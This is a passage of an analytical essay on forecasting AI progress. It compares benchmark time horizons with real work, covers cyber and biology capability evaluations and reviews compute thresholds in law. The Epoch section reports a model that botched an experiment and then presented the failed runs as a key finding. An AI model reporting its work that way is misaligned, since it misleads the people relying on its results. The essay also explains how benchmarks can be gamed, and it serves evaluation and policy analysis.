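Careful coverage can lose the caveats too. In its summary of that November article, Newsroom America says the original plot showed that the length of tasks models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months. METR's original headline figure was seven months, and the summary leaves out the 50 per cent success rate. GPT-5's horizon was more than five times as long at 50 per cent success as at 80 per cent, so a reader who took "successfully complete" to mean four times out of five would have overestimated the length of GPT-5's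 tasks more than fivefold.

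## From test scores to real work

Besides the caveats about METR's chart itself, a forecaster has to decide how much a test result implies about a job. Models do less well than their benchmark scores suggest in most of the evidence, which now includes randomised trials, companies' records of their own work and tests that people mark by hand. The important question for a forecast is whether performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a fixed amount or falls further behind every year.

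### How test tasks differ from jobs

Someone has to decide exactly what counts as success before a program can mark a task. A model therefore starts with a clear goal, finds most of what it needs in the instructions and can often check its progress within seconds. An employee may have to work out what a manager wants, remember why a colleague built a system in an odd way, and wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

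METR itself listed five differences between test tasks and real work, which Nathan Witkin quotes in Transformer. A program scores every task. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it.

METR's "messiness" rating counts how many of 16 such features a task has. No model passed more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, and even those were fairly tidy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. It also reports that success rose at a similar rate on both halves, so the low success rates that Witkin emphasises are no reason to expect slower growth.

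Models can also do better on real projects than their measured horizons suggest, if the goal is clear enough. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game. The results were imperfect, but each project would take people weeks or months. An agent writing a C compiler can find its own mistakes because C has a published standard and there are many existing programs to test the compiler on. A clear specification seems to matter more than whether the task is artificial.

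People also work much faster when they know the background. On issues from METR's own code, METR's engineers, who maintain it, were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. Witkin concludes that METR's human times, and therefore its horizons, are inflated. He is right for an employer who wants to replace an experienced engineer, but contractors are the fairer comparison for judging a model's ability, because the model is also new to the code.

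Witkin argues that this affects the slope too. Experts would reduce the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones, so METR's doubling time would lengthen. But he also cites METR's observation that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25 to 75 per cent of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Correcting for that would reduce the times for short tasks and make the doubling time shorter. He doesn't estimate the net effect.

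### Work that other people have to accept

Automated tests check only the behaviour their author thought to test. Maintainers of a software project also care whether a change is readable, repeats existing code or will cause trouble later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to METR's finding that maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark. If a model passes 80 per cent of the tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, it produces usable work on 40 per cent of the tasks. If maintainers keep accepting half as scores rise, the trend in scores still tracks usable work, which stays at half the score. But the accepted share will fall if models gain extra passes by fitting their changes more narrowly to the tests.

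Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement for their November update. Newsroom America describes one task in which models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and another in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But a count of zero useful designs does not show how far the models fell short, because some designs may have needed an hour's repair and others a fresh start.

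In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave partial credit, marking the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

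The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean they are 65 per cent of the way to automating the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. The report would have misled anyone who relied on it, no matter how many of the other requirements it met.

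Hong reports that by the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 was averaging 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. On a test of 11 tasks, failing one task completely instead of fully succeeding lowers the average by 9 points, so a few tasks could account for much of the difference. There may also be a real difference between the models that the general index doesn't show. Lee found that their predecessors had different strengths, with OpenAI's ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering.

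Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This could slow improvement, because a model gains little from writing a second report if it cannot tell which of the two is better.

### Trials with developers

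METR has also directly measured how much AI helps people. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they already knew, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

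The models of early 2025 had horizons of up to about an hour and were improving quickly, yet they slowed these developers down. The result does not extend to all programmers, because people who know a large project well benefit less from help and are set back more by code that doesn't follow its conventions.

METR then ran a larger trial with around 40 developers, in which newer models appeared to speed people up materially. But METR now considers this method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to speed the work up. For example, if half of a developer's one-hour tasks take 20 minutes with AI and the other half still take an hour, AI saves a third of the total time. But if the developer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial finds no saving. Many developers also now run several agents at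 once, so the time a task takes from start to finish no longer measures the effort it took.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot study by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, removed the choice of task. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make a script for training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only the two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working alone. The task is also one of the tidier kinds of research work, because a computer can measure a script's running time exactly.

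### OpenAI's record of delegated work

Companies can also count how often agents finish the tasks that staff give them. OpenAI did this for its own researchers in its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The first two rows of the table give the figures as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
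|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours finished without human help | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours finished without human help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by assigning every task in a band the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month. The 80 per cent row is the less reliable one because its horizons are far shorter than any task in the data.

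An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains the general approach. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. OpenAI updated the method for its November comparison.

The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, although the headline summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers more broadly to 46 per cent of "multi-hour research jobs". OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent does not measure the change in ability alone. A shift in delegation would exaggerate the improvement if researchers had learned which tasks suit agents, but would hide some of it if they had begun to trust agents with harder ones.

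Some evidence suggests that people are delegating more ambitious work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the share who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI's comparison within bands of task length removes the effect of longer tasks, but a four-hour task in October may still be harder for an agent than one in March.

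An agent can also be useful without finishing a task alone. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. Those answers suggest that the agents are valuable at work even though they fail most of the longer tasks when left alone.

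### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam argues that companies' internal figures show that the forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. He estimated benchmark horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google had measured at work by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. At an 80 per cent success rate, the ratio of benchmark to internal horizons was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. With horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

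Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare the companies' internal work with the whole field's frontier on 1 September, for which he calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they match the models. The larger ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, in line with the rough 16 minutes in the table.

One of several objections Naam records is that the index may convert benchmark results into horizons poorly. On the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 23 index points, or more than a year and a half of recent progress. The index would have to be wrong by that much, far more than its usual error, to explain the whole gap. But the formula came from earlier models, and the relationship could have changed since.

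Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI's test of models on its own work gives this some support, since the leading Claude model did much better than its index score suggested. However, a lead for Anthropic could not explain why OpenAI's models do worse on OpenAI's work than their index scores imply. It would only mean that the ratios for OpenAI and Google do not apply to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published comparable figures and redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment. Naam calls on Anthropic to release such data.

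Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for example because the researcher's idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to a system. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, so impossible tasks can greatly lower the measured 80 per cent horizon. Removing that many failures from OpenAI's October figures raises the implied horizon from 16 minutes to 44, which would cut a ratio of 33 to about 12.

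The two kinds of horizon may also measure human hours differently. METR times contractors who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same task will count as shorter at OpenAI. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors, so this difference could explain a large part of the factor of 33, and nearly all of it when combined with a moderate share of impossible tasks. But the engineers' advantage was measured on METR's own code and may be smaller elsewhere.

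Naam's comparison is still strong evidence that METR's hours don't measure how much of an employee's work a company can safely hand over to AI models. It is weaker evidence that the models are much less capable than the benchmarks suggest, because much of the gap could come from differences in what people counted.

### Why benchmark scores run ahead

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of attempts. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and luck will have affected the result. Newsroom America gives this as the reason the method has driven progress especially in coding and mathematics.

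The ease of checking cannot explain every difference. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Yet a computer can check a good deal about such code, including its speed and output. The size of the existing system and how much an agent has to know about it probably matter too.

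Contamination is a separate cause, which occurs when a test's questions or answers are in the text a model learned from, so the model can recall a solution instead of working one out. If a model could solve half of a test's tasks and had memorised the answers to a third of them, it would score about 67 per cent. METR acknowledges that about 34 per cent of the tasks in HCAST, the main collection behind its original chart, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families METR used. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

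The fact that a solution is public does not prove that a model memorised it. Even if models did memorise answers, the slope would be too steep only if newer models had memorised more of them than older ones. If contamination helps every model equally, it raises the whole line without changing the slope.

Even without contamination, a well-known benchmark can lose its meaning through Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort. Each unit spent on general ability adds one point to both the benchmark score and performance at work, while each unit spent on the benchmark's particular format adds three points to the score and none to performance at work. If all ten units go to general ability, both rise by ten. If half go to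 the format, the score rises by 20 but performance at work rises by only five, so a chart of the score would show faster progress even though progress at work had slowed.

A few tasks can have a large effect on METR's horizon, which leaves it open to this kind of pressure. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed everything between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model for such contests could have lengthened its horizon considerably without making it better at most software work.

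Hong and colleagues add a cause that lies in benchmark design rather than training. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. A large gain on such a test shows that a model outperforms its predecessors, but it may still perform well below an employee.

### A constant lag or a widening gap

If horizons on real work are shorter than horizons on benchmarks by a constant factor, forecasters can still use the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling a forecaster would add 18 months to every date. If horizons double more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay grows with every year of the forecast.

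Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The rough calculation from OpenAI's March and October figures supports him at that success rate, since the horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, a doubling time of about 19 months. The 50 per cent horizon, however, doubled about every five months. At that pace, it would grow from 2 hours 13 minutes in October to a 40-hour week in July 2028. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would get there in January 2028.

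The slow growth at 80 per cent could also come from impossible tasks. If one in five was impossible in both months, the 80 per cent horizon on the remaining tasks rose from 19 minutes to 44, doubling about every six months. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's pace. One in five is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that OpenAI's totals are not enough to tell whether the gap is widening. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by having people review a random sample of failed tasks and mark the impossible ones.

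Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that models' lag on tasks that are hard to check is constant, and puts it at a couple of years. He thinks sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. His best evidence is LMCA, a benchmark by the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which models and experts score more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continued, they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR's finding that models still do worse than people at judging philosophical arguments is consistent with that forecast.

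Todd also cites a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, on which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent in November. On a test of research taste, in which models design experiments and better designs need less computing power, progress sped up around the start of 2026. These results weaken the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and programming. But each comes from a test with a score, so developers can train for it, and Goodhart's law applies here too. Todd's figures on use avoid that problem, but they don't show how good the work is. For example, books with more than a quarter AI-generated text now earn about 10 per cent of book revenue, which shows only that people buy them.

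Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. He expects four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks, because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over and the usual training methods still work, only more slowly. He thinks it could take as little as a year if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn.

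The most direct test would be to give successive models the same work and have the same people judge it. Epoch AI has begun to do this. In February, one of its researchers tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Dropping finished tasks keeps a test difficult, but it also lowers the average score and can make a closing gap look constant. A forecaster would need scores that still include the dropped tasks.

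Even a constant lag in one skill can limit how much AI speeds up a whole job. If AI does 80 per cent of a researcher's work ten times as fast and cannot help with the rest, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up that 80 per cent a hundredfold raises the overall figure only to 4.8. OpenAI expects the parts of research that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and in August high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output.

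## From general ability to specific dangerous abilities

Forecasters have much better data on AI's general ability than on whether it can carry out a serious cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. If those skills improve along with general ability, forecasters can use the general trend to predict them. Whether they do is easier to check for cybersecurity, because cyberattacks happen in the kind of environment where developers already test models, while making a biological weapon also takes skilled laboratory work.

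### Hacking and the software trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes.

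In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, using data since late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over about the same period and at the same success rate, so the software trend was a good guide to the pace of progress in hacking until early 2026.

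Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's cyber trends implied. AISI cannot measure how much better, because it had few tasks left that the two models could not solve. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The jump may therefore have been larger in hacking than in software generally, but the evidence is weak because a single model rarely changes a fitted slope by much.

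AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against small company networks, including one attack that takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on these attacks in an early version of the model. A later version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A chart with one point per model would not show this difference between two versions with the same name. The networks had no active defences and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show whether it could attack a well-defended company.

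### What "ahead of trend" means

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's domain indices. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

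A model is seven months ahead of trend if the trend line reaches its score seven months after the model appeared. The lead in months is the model's height above the line divided by the line's monthly rise. A model 10.5 points above the line is seven months ahead if the line rises by 1.5 points a month, and 10.5 months ahead if it rises by 1 point a month. The figure measures how surprising a model is given the past pace, so the same jump in ability looks bigger in a field that had been improving slowly.

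The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Much of the jump came from four of them, including AISI's simulated networks and two new tests of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Several older benchmarks were close to saturation and could barely separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons also used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5.

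Epoch AI had to estimate the maximum achievable score on some benchmarks. In ExploitGym, one of the new tests, models try to take control of software through 898 known flaws, but the test's designers think only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws make this possible. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 per cent as a perfect score, so a model that exploits 292 of the flaws has its score adjusted from 33 per cent to 50 per cent. Epoch AI found that its results did not depend on the exact maximum, as long as it was at least 50 per cent.

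A model can become dangerous in one field without departing much from the general trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview was in line with that trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models. But he thinks its cybersecurity skills had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary".

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it. Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploitation, where Epoch AI considers the improvement clear. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The count was 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Mantell and Stewart report that it reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

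These counts do not show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose too. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to secure their software. An organisation that searches three times as much code with an equally good tool may find about three times as many flaws.

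Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers but said that it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the main advance may be in telling real flaws from false alarms. Mythos Preview can often write a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real and saves people from having to investigate false ones.

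The same skills help defenders, and the first visible effect was a rise in disclosed flaws. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that fears of a surge in hacking looked exaggerated. The article appeared only a month after the announcement, while Anthropic was restricting access, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers had the model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their findings. This requirement should slow unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

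### Biology tests and laboratory work

Models do very well on written tests of biology, and they help beginners do better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised the accuracy of people without expertise on computer-based problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.16. On many of the tests, beginners with AI came close to human experts or beat them.

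In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps with physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone could use the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

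| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people succeeded. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The estimated range for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecasters' expectation that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to underestimate how hard the work would be for both groups.

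Other results point to a modest benefit. Among participants with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. According to the news site DIGIT, a more positive report from AISI found that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The two findings are compatible if AI helps with some procedures much more than others.

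The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

### The steps between a score and a harm

Part of the gap between performance on written tests and in the laboratory comes from tacit skill, the practical knowledge people acquire by watching and doing, such as how to keep a sample sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. Beginners may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the other group.

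Someone trying to cause harm would face further obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and its supplies, so nobody had to obtain materials without attracting attention. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. However, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a more practised user might have got more help.

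Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and a beginner has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 90 per cent on the two steps that depend on written knowledge, the overall chance rises to about 10 per cent. Even perfect help with those two steps would raise it only to 12.5 per cent, so further gains on knowledge tests would add little risk. But if a later model also raised the chance on one of the practical steps to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 18 per cent, perhaps without any change in knowledge scores. A forecaster therefore needs to know which steps stop people and whether AI is getting better at those steps.

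Hacking involves fewer steps outside the computer, so scores on hacking tests should be a closer guide to harm. An attacker still needs access to a capable model, a way past its safeguards and a target with an unpatched flaw.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute, a single number, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also decide, on other grounds, that a model below the threshold does.

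California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and all three set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in both New York, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and California, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois law and New York's amended law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

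In October 2023 a federal executive order also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations above which developers had to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A more recent order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

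A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because chips get cheaper and developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. But better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models below the threshold. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Crox's estimate implies, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too broad and too narrow. California's law requires a yearly review of its definition, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first review.

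### Hooker's objection and the defence of a first filter

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker adds that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Compute also does not measure safety training, so a model with careful safeguards and one with none can have used the same amount.

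Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a very crude measure of risk. In their account, compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute had no other connection to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

They defend compute thresholds as a first filter, used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The safety measures a model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself. Compute suits the first stage because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test for abilities. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check it without seeing the model, and developers would find it hard to reduce without making the model worse.

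This defence answers much of Hooker's case, since a filter can be crude if false alarms do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside compared with doing nothing. But a dangerous model that falls below the line may get no further scrutiny, so the defence also depends on such misses being rare.

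Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, so that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models on an index of several risk measures. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it would select the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were. It would also require testing many models before regulators knew which to examine, which is the work a quick filter is meant to avoid.

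### A small distilled model

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is above every threshold. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text and training the student therefore take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP together, a quarter of the EU threshold and a fortieth of the state threshold, though the student may be nearly as capable as its teacher on many tasks.

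The AI Act's preamble suggests counting the compute used to generate training text. This example does so, but the student still falls below the threshold unless regulators also count the compute used to train the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU could still classify such a model as risky based on benchmarks or other indicators. According to JD Supra, New York's original law explicitly covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. A later State Senate bill repealed and replaced that version, and the current definition does not mention distillation.

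Hooker is right that the threshold misses a smaller model distilled from a larger one. But Heim and Koessler's filter would have caught the larger model first, so regulators could have learned about its dangerous abilities before anyone copied them into the smaller one. The filter therefore works better for discovering that a new ability exists than for controlling its spread, since a company that distils someone else's model might never have to notify anyone.

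### A model that computes for longer

A user can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computation for each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rough rule that using ten times as much computation per answer improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual computation per answer would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10²⁷ FLOP, while its actual training compute stayed below every legal threshold. The main limit is that many ways of using extra computation stop helping after a while, although developers keep finding better ones.

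When AISI tested a dangerous ability on simulated company networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in its horizon tests, and found that performance would probably still improve with more. By Ord's rule, a 40-fold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a 13-fold increase in training compute.

Heim and Koessler anticipated such improvements and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. Under Ord's rule, a 27-fold increase in the compute a model uses to answer would use up that margin. Heim and Koessler also doubted that improvements after training would let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and they recommended counting only the initial training run. They wrote before large-scale reinforcement learning became common, and California and New York were right to count the compute used for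 it.

A count of training compute cannot include what users do with a model later. Ord notes that a threshold covering the compute a model uses to answer would have to regulate particular uses of the model instead of the model itself, which is much harder to enforce. He suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but acknowledges that this would complicate the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning is also a problem, because it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute and so barely changes the total.

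Both examples suggest that a small training run is no longer good evidence that a model is safe. A very large run is still good evidence that a model may have new abilities, which is a reason to test it for dangerous ones.

### Testing each ability separately

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that model capabilities are a better guide to risk than training compute and are easier to evaluate than risk itself. Several developers therefore set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) now requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. The law thus combines a compute filter with ability tests, much as Heim and Koessler proposed, but lets companies choose the thresholds.

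Companies have set formal thresholds for different abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked three areas, each with a "high" and a "critical" level: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI-accelerated research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate. A model could therefore reach a formal cybersecurity threshold at OpenAI, while Anthropic had no such threshold for a similar model.

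Testing each dangerous ability separately can reveal a jump like Mythos Preview's, which a compute total cannot do. But these tests miss dangers that nobody has chosen to test for, and they can understate the ones they measure. If AISI had tested only the early version of Mythos Preview, it would not have seen a model complete the second network. A low score may mean that a model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it too few tokens or poor tools. The tests also don't show whether a model that scores high would ever use the ability unprompted.

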